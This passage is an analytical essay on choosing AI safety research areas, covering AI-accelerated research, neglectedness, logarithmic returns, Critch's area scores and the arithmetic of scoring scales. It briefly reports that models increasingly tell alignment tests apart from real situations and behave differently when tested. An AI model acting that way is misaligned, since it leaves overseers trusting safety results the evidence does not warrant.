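AI research tools also change the yearly figures in the two-stage example. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. These figures are people's guesses about their own work. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, and argued that coding agents had plausibly more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagreed.

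The value of learning depends on who gets the extra output. In the table, better tools arrive at the end of the second year, just as the researcher finishes learning.

| Effect of the tools after year 2 | Output without the training | Output with the training | Years needed for learning first to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Double everyone's output | 16 | 24 | 3.3 |
| Do most of what the training would have taught | 11 | 12 | 12 |
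| Make trained judgement more valuable | 8 | 20 | 2.8 |

Learning becomes more attractive even when AI tools help everyone equally, because the researcher gives up two years of relatively slow work. It becomes much less attractive when the tools replace the skill being learned, so before starting a long course of study, a researcher should ask whether AI will soon do what the course teaches.

Programming is the obvious skill to worry about. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and running model training, from research, which includes choosing and interpreting experiments. METR's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 suggested that the model's research ability lagged behind its engineering. According to *METR*, a reference page on the organisation, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task,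 but it judged ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

Those weaknesses may not last. Bot Mutiny reported that by November AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant abilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure. A student trying to choose a skill that AI will not replace is forecasting how these abilities will develop.

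### Acting now or learning to check AI's work

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) favours work that pays off within 6 to 12 months. For technical people outside AI companies, this means measuring how fast AI is progressing and how much of AI research is automated, or investigating incidents and signs that models are misaligned. The results could support a pause. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on alignment and control, especially of the first automated researchers, in case superintelligent AI arrives soon.

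In a June 2026 talk, Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein warned young researchers that long academic plans are risky because a single prompt might soon produce a result that takes them two years, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026). But he also told them not to let AI write their first drafts, because they would be handing over their thinking as well.

Phillip Isola, who supervises doctoral students at MIT, argues for continuing to learn in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (Isola, 2026). Isola thinks people will want humans who deeply understand each part of the research, perhaps most of all if AI becomes smarter than they are. Isola expects becoming an expert to take only a little less time than before, because the human brain limits how fast people learn. Forecasts may also be wrong by a factor of ten, and a doctoral student can change direction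 when the field does.

Some support for this comes from how people check AI's work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Automation could free researchers to do more oversight, but it could also take away the hands-on work that taught them to spot errors. METR's *Notes* give two examples of what an inexperienced checker could miss. Maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. More recently, researchers found that models were getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often by noticing that a situation looked fake, so somebody who knew only the pass rate on the alignment tests would think the model was safer than the evidence warranted.

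Jurkovic and Isola both recommend work much like their own, so their advice calls for some caution. Isola was also writing for AI students in general and treated love of research as reason enough for a doctorate, but it is not enough for someone who aims to prevent extinction. The work Jurkovic wants done soon depends on people who have already learned a lot. Much of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and weighing them took skilled people.

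An experienced researcher who could already join such an assessment has little reason to begin a two-year course instead. A student who cannot yet contribute much has good reason to keep learning, but should choose skills for directing and checking AI research and use them on real problems within months. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. If they are right, people who can tell a real improvement in safety from an apparent one will become more valuable as AI does more of the work.

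### Learning without publishing

Critch's definition of educational value covers both studying an area and contributing to it, but only contributing gives other people new methods to use. For example, a company can use a published improvement in multi-agent reinforcement learning to run its fleet of machines. In the equation, studying the area has a value of L, while contributing to it has a value of L plus m(B − C), which may be negative.

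Researchers often learn more by contributing to an area than by reading its papers, since experiments fail in ways that papers leave out and reviewers find mistakes. Suppose reading gives learning worth 3 units and original research gives 4, but the published results do 2 units of harm. Reading is the better choice, because original research nets only 2 units. If the harm were only 0.5 units, original research would net 3.5 and be better than reading.

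A researcher can get some of the extra learning without much of the harm by repeating published experiments, or by running small new ones and keeping the results private. Keeping work from the public is not enough to avoid the harm if an employer uses it, since an engineer at an AI company may speed up its products without publishing anything.

### "I am learning" as an excuse

A researcher who enjoys well-paid work on AI capabilities can always say they are doing it to learn. This may be true, but it is hard to refute because the benefit comes later and others can't see what the researcher has learned, while the harm is already happening. People have also defended RLHF as a prerequisite for later safety work, but outsiders can at least check whether that work was published.

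In the two-stage example, if the researcher's work during the two years of learning does 3 units of harm a year instead of 3 units of good, the break-even point rises from 4.5 years to 7.5. If there is also a 10% chance that the researcher never leaves the harmful work, it rises to 10.8 years, and with a 20% chance it rises to 24. Above about 27%, learning first never breaks even.

The excuse is easier to believe if the researcher can name, before starting, the skill they need, the later project that needs it and the date they will leave. They should also be able to explain why reading, or working in a less harmful area, would not teach them the same thing. After six months, colleagues could check whether the researcher has applied anything they learned to work on existential safety. If the researcher postpones the leaving date twice while accepting promotions, that is fairly good evidence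 about q.

Past cases would provide a better estimate than anyone's intentions. One could follow everyone who joined a capabilities team in a given year, said they were joining to learn, and set a date for leaving. The share who moved to safety work by that date would be a first estimate of 1 − q. Some of those who stayed may have changed their minds for good reasons, so an interviewer would need to ask what they had learned that made staying better. It would also help to compare those who left with similar people who went straight into safety work, since a talented group might have reached 12 units a year without first joining a capabilities team.

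## How neglect changes the value of one more researcher

Researchers take what they have learned from one area to another, but the rest of their effect depends on who else is working on the subject. One more person usually matters less in a crowded area, so career advice often favours neglected areas. But people use "neglected" to mean two different things.

### Few people or little progress

"Neglected" can mean that few researchers work on an area, or that the area has made much less progress than it needs. An area with 400 researchers might need 4,000, while the 20 researchers in another might have nearly finished.

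Critch scored neglect as missing progress, and found human-robot interaction uniquely difficult to score. The field was established and lively in 2020, but very neglected compared with Critch's ambition for practically all AI researchers to move into it. The table therefore gives it 5, 4 and 3 for 2015, 2020 and 2030. For readers who wanted "a strong founder effect", the extra influence people have when they join a field while it is small, Critch suggested 4, 3 and 2 instead. A gap of one point seems too small, since a field that ought to include most of AI research is still very far from that size.

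The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) found "neglectedness" ambiguous for this reason and preferred "uncrowdedness" when he meant that few people were looking at a problem. He also distinguished a problem's absolute priority, which is how much the world should spend on it in total, from its marginal priority, which is how much good a little extra spending would do. Suppose one place has a little gold that is easy to dig up, and another has a lot that is harder to reach. The first person should go to the small deposit and the next ten to the large one. Critch's main scores for human-robot interaction are about absolute priority, but a student choosing between two research groups needs to know their marginal priority.

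*Everything is neglected*, an essay about charitable giving, argues that both uses of the word are nearly meaningless, because almost every cause gets less money than it would in an ideal world and less than some other cause. Clean energy, for example, is poorly funded compared with university education but well funded compared with farmed animals. The essay recommends comparing only the options that somebody is actually choosing between, and defining them narrowly. For the student, this means counting the people who work on each group's particular problem, rather than everyone in AI safety.

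### Three ratios

Effective altruists usually consider neglect together with importance and tractability, which is how easily extra work solves a problem. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created this framework, according to *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours worked with Oxford researchers to make the framework more precise. In 2017 it replaced a qualitative rating of tractability with a number, the share of the problem that would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it.

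In terms of researchers, the good that one more person does is the product of three ratios:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in researchers) × (% increase in researchers ÷ extra researcher)

The ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglect. The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra researcher. The equation is therefore true by definition, and it is useful only if the three parts are easier to estimate than the whole. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) points out that such exact definitions also remove what made the factors useful as rules of thumb, and probably do not describe how people use them.

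Neglect is the easiest part to estimate because it requires only a headcount. If R people work in an area, one more is an increase of 1/R. But this doesn't show that small areas are better. If doubling the number of researchers in a small area achieved much less than doubling it in a large one, the difference in tractability could cancel the difference in neglect.

### Logarithmic returns

The case for small areas depends on how progress slows as more people join. Cotton-Barratt argued that in a field with many different problems, total progress tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested, because problems vary enormously in difficulty and researchers tend to solve the easy ones first. Suppose a field gets its first important result after 10 person-years of work, its second after a total of 20, its third after 40 and its fourth after 80. Each result after the first takes as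 much work as all the earlier ones together, so each doubling of total effort adds one result.

If P is the percentage of the problem solved, this pattern is

P = k ln R + constant

where k measures tractability. The extra progress from a small increase in R is the derivative, k/R. If solving 1% of the problem is worth S, one more researcher is worth

S × k / R

Under logarithmic returns, then, tractability is the same at every size and the value of another researcher falls in proportion to 1/R.

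If two equally important areas have 20 and 400 people, and doubling either would solve another 5% of its problem, then k is 5/ln 2, or about 7.2. One more person would solve 7.2 × ln(21/20) = 0.35% of the problem in the small area and 7.2 × ln(401/400) = 0.018% in the large one. That person is worth about 20 times as much in the small area. The large area would have to be about 20 times as important or as tractable to make up for this.

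Some evidence supports this pattern. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year stayed roughly level while research spending grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this result, though Cotton-Barratt noted that there may be other reasons for it. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported a similar pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries.

Cotton-Barratt also reached a similar formula in 2014 without setting out to. He considered a single problem of unknown difficulty, with a benefit B for each year sooner it is solved. If the chance that one more unit of resources solves it this year is k/z, where z is everything invested so far, the expected benefit of that unit is kB/z. He took the resemblance to the three factors as some evidence for them. In this model, tractability depends on the logarithm of how much work may remain. It therefore rarely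 changes the answer by more than a factor of about ten, provided the problem can be solved at all and might turn out to be easy.

The z in this formula counts all past work, while R counts the people working now. If two fields have grown at the same steady rate, z is proportional to R, so R can be used in its place to compare them. But a field that has had 20 researchers for forty years has far fewer easy problems left than a new field with 20 researchers.

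Logarithmic returns are less likely in very young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. He found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but one closer to a square root in new ones. The advantage of working in the small area depends heavily on this curve.

| Total progress grows with | Value of one more person among 20, compared with one more among 400 |
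|---|---|
| The logarithm of R | 20 times |
| The square root of R | 4.5 times |
| R itself | The same |
| The square of R | One-twentieth |

The table assumes that both areas are on the same curve. A new area with 20 researchers and a mature area with 400 may be on different curves, in which case the ratio of headcounts is little help in judging where one more researcher would add more.

### Work that needs a team

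At the very start of a field, each new researcher may add more than the last. *A cause can be too neglected* (Šimčikas, 2020) points out that the first people to work on a problem have to build up the knowledge from nothing, often in a new organisation where everyone is a beginner, and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. Šimčikas had previously counted it as an advantage that seemingly nobody was working on the welfare of baitfish, or of rodents fed to pet snakes. A doctoral student in an empty research area has similar trouble finding a supervisor, a data set or a competent reviewer.

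The formula also fails when R is zero, because adding one person is then an infinite percentage increase. A reader of Šimčikas's essay suggested measuring neglect for the amount one is prepared to invest. One researcher might spend a whole career on set-up work, while a funder who pays for ten could have them finish it and go on to the research.

Suppose a group that builds tools for verifying treaties would do 100 units of good with five people and none with fewer. If four have already joined, the fifth adds all 100 units. If nobody has joined, the first member achieves something only if four more follow. Suppose the chance of that is 10%, and each of the four would otherwise have done 15 units of good elsewhere. The first member's expected contribution is then 0.1 × (100 − 60) = 4 units. Someone who could do 8 units of good in an existing group would do more good there, unless they can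 raise the chance of recruiting the other four above 20%.

### Areas that others avoid for a reason

An area may have few researchers because capable people looked at it and left. 80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. For example, few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. 80,000 Hours suggests asking why markets, governments and other people who want to do good would not solve the problem.

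Critch's reasons for the neglect scores partly answer this question. Critch did not expect anyone to neglect robustness, because technology companies cannot sell unreliable products. He expected side-effect minimisation to stay neglected because too little legal attention goes to harms that several systems cause together. This legal gap has nothing to do with how hard the technical problem is, so it is a bad reason for neglect in 80,000 Hours' sense, which counts in favour of considering the area.

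Accounting for others' judgement can greatly reduce the apparent advantage of a small area. Suppose that before looking at the headcounts, a student thinks any area has a 50% chance of being workable. Suppose also that 80% of workable areas grow large, compared with 20% of unworkable ones, and the rest stay small. A small area then has a 20% chance of being workable, and a large one has an 80% chance. Because the small area is a quarter as likely to be workable, its 20-fold advantage from logarithmic returns falls to 5-fold. If everybody else had the same aims as the student and chose perfectly, they would already have moved to wherever they could do most good, and headcounts would not help the student choose.

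*tlevin's quick takes* argues that people overuse the idea of neglect and should estimate importance and tractability at the present margin directly. It accepts that neglect may be useful for scanning thousands of possible causes. But someone choosing between two groups has time to read their recent papers and ask what one more researcher would do there.

An unstudied question is not more valuable simply because it is far from what people already know. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) presents an economic model in which a question's novelty affects both the value of the answer and the difficulty of finding it, and the benefit of a discovery does not keep rising with novelty. But in this model, research on questions more novel than is best in the short run can still be worthwhile, because it can improve the later growth of knowledge.

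### Counting the same advantage twice

If few people have worked on a problem, some easy results are probably still available. Under logarithmic returns, 1/R already includes this advantage, so it should not also raise the tractability score. Hendrycks and a colleague came close to counting it twice when writing about an approach they call Pragmatic AI Safety. They rated research areas from one to three dots on each of the three factors. "Power-averseness", which means training models not to gain more power than they need, got three dots for neglect because only a handful of people worked on it. Under tractability, they mentioned how much easy work was left "since almost no work has been performed". They also had a separate reason for caution, because the area relies on a less developed part of machine learning, and gave it two dots for tractability.

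Using Critch's scores in the three-factor framework would count importance twice. Critch measures neglect against the progress an area needs, and calls interpretability fairly neglected "relative to its value". Anyone who multiplied that score by the helpfulness score would credit a valuable area once for its value and again for getting less attention than that value deserves.

People can also define an area more broadly for one factor than for another. In 2020, Critch gave fairness only 3 for neglect, but considered fairness research aimed at society-wide safety quite neglected. A student might combine the benefits of the whole field with the headcount of that small part. If the field has 400 people and the part has 20, this makes the work look 20 times as valuable as it should. 80,000 Hours handles this mismatch by counting only people who work on a problem deliberately, and lowering the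 tractability score if others are solving much of it by accident.

### Small areas that do harm

When an area's results do more harm than good, joining it does more harm if few researchers already work there. Suppose that doubling the work in an area would lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points through its good uses and raise it by 0.3 through its bad ones. With logarithmic returns, one more person raises the risk by about 0.014 points if 20 people already work there and by about 0.0007 points if 400 do.

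The good and bad results of one area can also have different numbers of people looking for them. Cotton-Barratt argues that extra work on a problem usually brings the solution forward, because others would have found it later. If 400 people are working towards a result when it arrives, one extra year of work brings it forward by 1/400 of a year, or about 22 hours. If only 20 people are, the same year brings it forward by about 18 days.

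Suppose 400 engineers want to use interpretability to build stronger models faster, and 20 researchers want to use it to verify treaties. A student's work helps both groups equally. The dangerous result arrives 22 hours sooner and the protective one 18 days sooner. The work does more good than harm unless each day gained on the dangerous result does over 20 times as much harm as each day gained on the protective one does good. So the student can do good even in an area whose total effect is harmful, because industry would soon have found the dangerous result anyway.

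Agent foundations might be the reverse. If hardly anyone in industry is looking for a deep theory of decisions, a researcher who finds one may bring its misuse forward by years. The student should therefore count the people who would find the dangerous result separately from those who would find the protective one.

Both calculations assume that other people carry on as before. But a striking paper can attract hundreds of engineers to a method they had ignored, and bring the dangerous result forward by much more than 22 hours. A paper can also attract people to the search for protective results, which matters most where few people are already searching.

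### Neglected now or neglected later

Cotton-Barratt's calculation uses the number of researchers at the time of the discovery, which may be much larger than today's. If a solution needs a fixed amount of work, one person's work for a year now saves the field the same amount of work later. By then the field may have 400 people, who would do that work in 22 hours, so the solution would arrive only 22 hours sooner. Someone who joins a field of 20 people just before it becomes popular may therefore do very little to speed up its big results.

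But a danger may arrive before the field has grown. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early. One reason is that more people will probably work on these risks later. An extra person-year of research adds 5% to the total if the danger arrives after 20 person-years, but 0.25% if it arrives after 400. Early work is available in both cases, while later work is available only in the second.

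A student therefore also has to forecast neglect. In the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview from the late 2010s, Cotton-Barratt said that part of research strategy is asking what kinds of work "we're going to have lots of" and what kinds will be scarce. Such forecasts can mislead. The interview suggested that years spent making neural networks transparent might be wasted because the most advanced AI would probably use designs far different from those of the time, but the leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks.

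### Critch's forecasts for 2030

Critch made explicit forecasts for ten areas, and by late 2026 more than half of the decade they cover had passed. The reasons given for four of the forecasts can be compared with what has happened since.

| Area | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 | Critch's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 | 2 | Companies will need it to develop products faster |
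| Preference learning | 1 | 0 | Advertisers have always needed it, and each new way of training AI will need its own version |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 4 | 0 | Systems that learn together give each other useful training tasks |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 7 | Academic work on it has hardly grown |

Interpretability has become crowded, as Critch expected. Arb Research's survey lists 44 papers and posts for 2025 on just one way of studying a network's internals. It is much harder to say whether the field has made two-thirds of the progress it was missing. Models have become larger and more capable since 2020, so there is more to understand. With mature interpretability, a developer could look inside a model to check whether it was behaving well only because it had detected that it was being tested. No government yet relies on interpretability to verify an AI treaty, which Critch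 thought might be its most important use. A score of 2 by 2030 looks plausible as a measure of attention but doubtful as a measure of progress.

If neglect means a lack of attention, preference learning is the forecast's clearest success. Since ChatGPT, learning from people's judgements has become a normal part of building chatbots. Critch was right about commercial incentives, although chatbots turned out to matter more than the advertising he had emphasised. But a neglect score of 0 should mean that the area has all the progress it needs, and in Ren and colleagues' comparison sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. Somebody who thinks extinction could come from systems that misread what people want would still see a great deal of work to do. Critch could defend the 0 because he thought existential safety needed little from preference learning.

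The forecast for multi-agent reinforcement learning is difficult to check because the subject has changed. Critch meant systems that learn by trial and error while they interact. Much recent work on several AI systems instead uses language models that companies have mostly trained one at a time and then set to work together. Counting papers with "multi-agent" in the title would include a lot of product engineering, while counting only papers on learning together would miss much of what now matters for safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with $15 million for research on how AI systems can cooperate for everyone's benefit, but that is far from showing that the area will need nothing more by 2030. Critch thought that most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades came from the complex behaviour possible among many interacting systems, and from people underestimating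 that complexity.

Agent foundations is the clearest example of how poorly headcount can track progress. In 2020, Critch thought that about half of the world's progress in the area came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had relatively few people working on it. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations team left later that year. Some of the team's members have continued elsewhere, and Arb Research's survey lists 10 papers and posts on the subject for 2025. That count can't be compared directly with 2020, but the area has lost the institution that Critch credited with about half of its progress, and it may well be more neglected by headcount than it was then.

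By Critch's own measure, the area's neglect may still have fallen. Existing results remain even if every researcher leaves, so neglect can rise only if the amount of progress needed grows faster than the results. If powerful AI is arriving sooner than Critch expected, people may need a good theory of goals and decisions more urgently, but that doesn't necessarily mean they need more of it. To find out, somebody would have to list the results the area needs and check which of them exist, because counting researchers can't settle the question.

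Headcounts also leave out the research that AI does. If 20 people work in an area and AI tools double everybody's output, the area is as neglected as before, because a newcomer does the work of two people and the other 20 do the work of 40, so the newcomer still adds one-twentieth. But suppose 20 people work on interpretability and a company sets AI agents to do as much of that research as 380 people would. A newcomer then adds only 1/400, and the area is crowded even though it has few people. A student choosing an area in late 2026 should ask how much computing power it gets, as well as how many people work in it.

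## What a score out of ten can represent

LessWrong listed Critch's essay among its best posts of 2020. One reviewer on the forum valued it highly but found its table confusing, because it does not separate fields that do little for existential safety from fields that both help and harm it. The 3 for agent foundations surprised the reviewer, who then found the reasons for it much more complex. Possible misuse of the theory had lowered that score but not the 4 for side-effect minimisation, and somebody who saw only the two numbers would think the areas were alike.

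Sometimes a single result has both good and bad uses, and a researcher cannot have the benefit without the harm. In other cases, an area contains both good and bad projects, so a careful researcher can choose among them. Suppose every project in one area is worth 3 units, while in another area half the projects are worth 10 and half are worth −4, so the average is also 3. A researcher with an 80% chance of picking a good project can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 units in the mixed area, but only 3 in the uniform one. If the chance is only 30%, the expected value in the mixed area is 0.2. Critch's advice to be selective about applications of agent foundations makes sense only if the area is at least partly mixed in this way.

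A scale from 0 to 10 also has no negative scores for areas that do more harm than good, although Critch's definition of helpfulness allows for such areas by counting harmful uses. Critch did not say which score means no effect. If it is 0, all ten areas do some good, since the lowest score for helpfulness is 1. If it is 3, agent foundations makes no difference on balance, while robustness, preference learning and multi-agent reinforcement learning all increase the risk of extinction. Critch called robustness and preference learning "not particularly helpful", which sounds more like little or no benefit than harm, but his argument about earlier deployment suggests harm.

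### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether it makes sense to add or multiply such scores depends on the kind of scale they form. The standard account of scales came out of a British committee's seven-year argument, which ended without agreement, over whether anyone could measure sensations such as loudness. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) replied that measurement takes several forms, each of which permits different arithmetic.

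| Scale | Example | Changes that preserve its meaning | What the numbers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Saying which is greater; finding the middle value |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding any constant | Also comparing differences and taking averages |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also saying that one is twice the other |

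On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero point is a convention, so the ratio between two values depends on which scale is used. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as one at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. Length has a true zero, so a plank that is twice as long as another in feet is also twice as long in metres.

Stevens thought that loudness could be measured on a ratio scale, because listeners had judged the ratios between pairs of tones. Critch could similarly be asked how many contributions to fairness would do as much good as one contribution to interpretability. If his answers for different pairs of areas were consistent with each other, they would support a ratio scale. The essay contains no such comparisons, so a cautious reader can rely only on the order of the scores within each column.

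Many statisticians find Stevens's rules too strict. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal scores often gives useful results, and that the error depends on how unequal the steps between scores are. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that banning a calculation because of the scale type does not work in practice. They retell a 1953 story by Frederic Lord in which a professor who sells football shirt numbers is accused of selling unusually low ones to first-year students. The numbers are only names, but a statistician averages them because the average helps show whether the students' numbers were too low.

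By the same reasoning, one can average Critch's helpfulness scores to describe how he used the scale. The three areas with many people average 7 and the three without people average 2. These averages do not show that a researcher would do three and a half times as much good in the first group, because that depends on how much good each point represents.

Velleman and Wilkinson also cite a list of data types that distinguishes amounts, which cannot fall below zero, from balances, which can be positive or negative. Educational value is an amount, at least as Critch uses it. Neglect is close to being an amount, and Critch forecast that it would be 0 for two areas by 2030. Helpfulness is a balance of good and bad effects, so a scale from 0 to 10 suits it least of the three.

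### Ranking the ten areas

Critch listed the areas by social complexity rather than merit. He gave no rule for combining the columns, so anyone who wants to pick a single best area has to supply their own. In the table below, H is helpfulness, E is educational value and N is neglect in 2020.

| Research area | H + E + N | H × N + E | H + 2E + N | H × E × N | (H − 3) × E × N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
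| Out-of-distribution robustness | 8 | 7 | 12 | 12 | −24 |
| Agent foundations | 19 | 32 | 27 | 192 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 12 | 14 | 18 | 48 | −24 |
| Preference learning | 6 | 5 | 10 | 4 | −8 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 13 | 24 | 17 | 80 | 20 |
| Human-robot interaction | 17 | 31 | 24 | 168 | 84 |
| Interpretability | 20 | 54 | 26 | 288 | 180 |
| Fairness | 14 | 23 | 19 | 90 | 45 |
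| Computational social choice | 19 | 42 | 26 | 245 | 140 |
| Accountability | 18 | 59 | 21 | 168 | 105 |

Interpretability comes first in the plain sum, with 20 points. Accountability comes first under H × N + E, with 59 against 54 for interpretability. If educational value counts double, agent foundations comes first with 27, one point ahead of both interpretability and social choice.

People could defend any of these rules. A student who expects to change fields later has a reason to count educational value twice. H × N + E has the same form as V = m(B − C) + L, with neglect as a proxy for the share that one more researcher adds. But it assumes that a point of educational value is worth one unit of H × N. If it is worth k units, accountability ranks first when k is below about 2.7, interpretability when k is between 2.7 and 12, and agent foundations when k is above 12. Critch's essay gives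 no way to estimate k.

Multiplying the three columns avoids such an exchange rate, because doubling every score in one column doubles every product and doesn't change the order. But for multiplication to work, a score of zero has to mean none of the thing being scored. Agent foundations ranks third under H × E × N, with 192. If a helpfulness of 3 means no effect, the scorer should subtract 3 from each helpfulness score before multiplying, and agent foundations then falls to zero and seventh place. The same subtraction doesn't change the order under a plain sum, because every total falls by 3.

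Multiplying by educational value also gives nonsensical results when helpfulness is negative. Multi-agent reinforcement learning gets −1 × 6 × 4 = −24 in the last column. If its educational value rose from 6 to 10, the product would fall to −40, even though being able to learn more from an area should count in its favour.

Adding the scores is also unreliable if they are only ordinal. Suppose Critch had written 10 instead of 8 for the neglect of agent foundations in 2020. The order of the neglect scores would not change, because agent foundations was already the most neglected of the ten areas. But its plain sum would rise to 21, ahead of interpretability.

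The order within the columns is still enough to rule out six areas for first place. Interpretability scores at least as high as robustness, multi-agent reinforcement learning, preference learning, side-effect minimisation and fairness in every column, and higher in at least one. Computational social choice beats human-robot interaction in the same way. If a higher score is better in every column, no sensible rule can put any of those six first. The other four, agent foundations, interpretability, social choice and accountability, can each come first under some simple rule. For example, leaving out neglect and counting educational value twice puts social choice first, with 21. Choosing among the four requires deciding how much helpfulness is worth giving up for more educational value or more neglect.

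### Range compression and logarithmic scores

Research areas may also differ in value by far more than a ten-point scale can show. Suppose the best area is a thousand times as valuable as the worst and gets a 10, and every point is worth the same. An area a tenth as valuable as the best then gets a 1, and anything worth less than a twentieth of the best rounds to 0. An area worth a twenty-fifth of the best would get the same score as the worst area, despite being 40 times as valuable.

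Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) calls this effect range compression. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that it affects any method that sorts quantities into ranges. The scorer can avoid it with a logarithmic scale, on which each point multiplies the value by the same factor. If each point doubles the value, ten points cover a factor of 1,024. Critch's 8 for interpretability and 1 for robustness would then mean that interpretability is 128 times as helpful as robustness, compared with 8 times on a ratio scale. Critch did not say whether he intended either scale.

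80,000 Hours uses a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much, because the quantities being scored vary so widely. For example, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming. The first figure is at least 3,000 times the second, a difference of about seven points.

To combine quantities that multiply, people have to add their logarithmic scores, because log(AB) = log A + log B. Suppose one problem scores 4 for importance and 4 for neglect, and another scores 2 and 6. On the 80,000 Hours scale, the original quantities are 100 × 100 and 10 × 1,000, which both equal 10,000. Adding the scores gives 8 for each problem, but multiplying them gives 16 and 12, which wrongly ranks the first problem higher.

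80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another if their totals differ by four points or more, a factor of 100. It treats a difference of three points or less as a close call, even though three points represent a factor of about 32. Some of its totals imply that one problem is 10,000 times as good to work on as another. It does not believe this, because a very high total may be a mistake and work on a seemingly unimportant problem can turn out to be unexpectedly useful.

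Logarithms solve range compression but make harm harder to score, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. A scorer would have to score benefit and harm separately and convert both back before subtracting. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a benefit of 8 and a harm of 7 stand for 10,000 units and about 3,200, so the net benefit is about 6,800. Subtracting the scores directly gives 1, which shows only that the benefit is about three times the harm. The scorer would also have to convert educational value back, because what a researcher learns adds to the other benefits rather than multiplying them.

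### Multiplying scores in engineering

Engineers have multiplied scores out of ten for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe its effect would be, how often its cause occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), the method dates back to 1949, and Ford brought it from the military to the car industry in the 1970s.

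Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) collected criticisms of the method in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*. Only 12% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the highest possible score below 1,000 is 900. Up to 24 combinations of ratings give the same product. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the product if the other two ratings are both 8, but only 1 if they are both 1.

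Some of these criticisms are weaker than they sound. Gaps between the possible numbers do no harm if the order is right, and a severe failure does matter more when it is frequent and hard to detect. A more serious problem is that the ratings are not proportional to the quantities they represent, as multiplying them requires. Ciani and colleagues compare two failures with the same severity and detection ratings, one rated 4 for occurrence and the other 5. The second happens twice as often, but its risk priority number is only 25% higher (75 instead of 60). If each step doubles the frequency, the occurrence ratings are logarithmic and the team should not multiply them. The trade publication Quality Digest treats the ratings as only ordinal and calls the calculation "bad math".

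The 2018 edition of IEC 60812, the international standard for the method, includes an alternative that adds the three ratings when they are on logarithmic scales. This removes the gaps, but it gives only 28 possible totals, and 75 combinations of ratings produce the most common one. Ciani and colleagues concluded that none of the simple alternatives solves every problem without creating others, and that the old formula is still suitable in many cases.

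Neither adding nor multiplying the ratings settles how much severity should count. In Barsalou's example, one failure threatens life (severity 10), but the factory is very likely to catch it (detection 2). Another is almost unnoticeable to customers (severity 2), but the factory will probably miss it (detection 10). If both have an occurrence rating of 6, both products are 120 and both sums are 18. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older practice required engineers to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number.

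In 2019 the American car industry group AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a method called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). Engineers look up each combination of ratings in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low. Severity matters most, followed by occurrence and then detection. The life-threatening failure gets a high priority and the barely noticeable one a low priority. If the priority is high, the team must make an improvement or write down why the existing precautions are enough.

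A lookup table suits ordinal ratings because it needs no arithmetic. The people who write it have to decide which combinations are worse, and others can see and dispute those decisions. In a table for research areas, they could rule that a harmful area never gets a high priority, however neglected it is. But a table with only three priority levels brings back range compression, so a team with fifty high-priority failures still has to decide which to deal with first.

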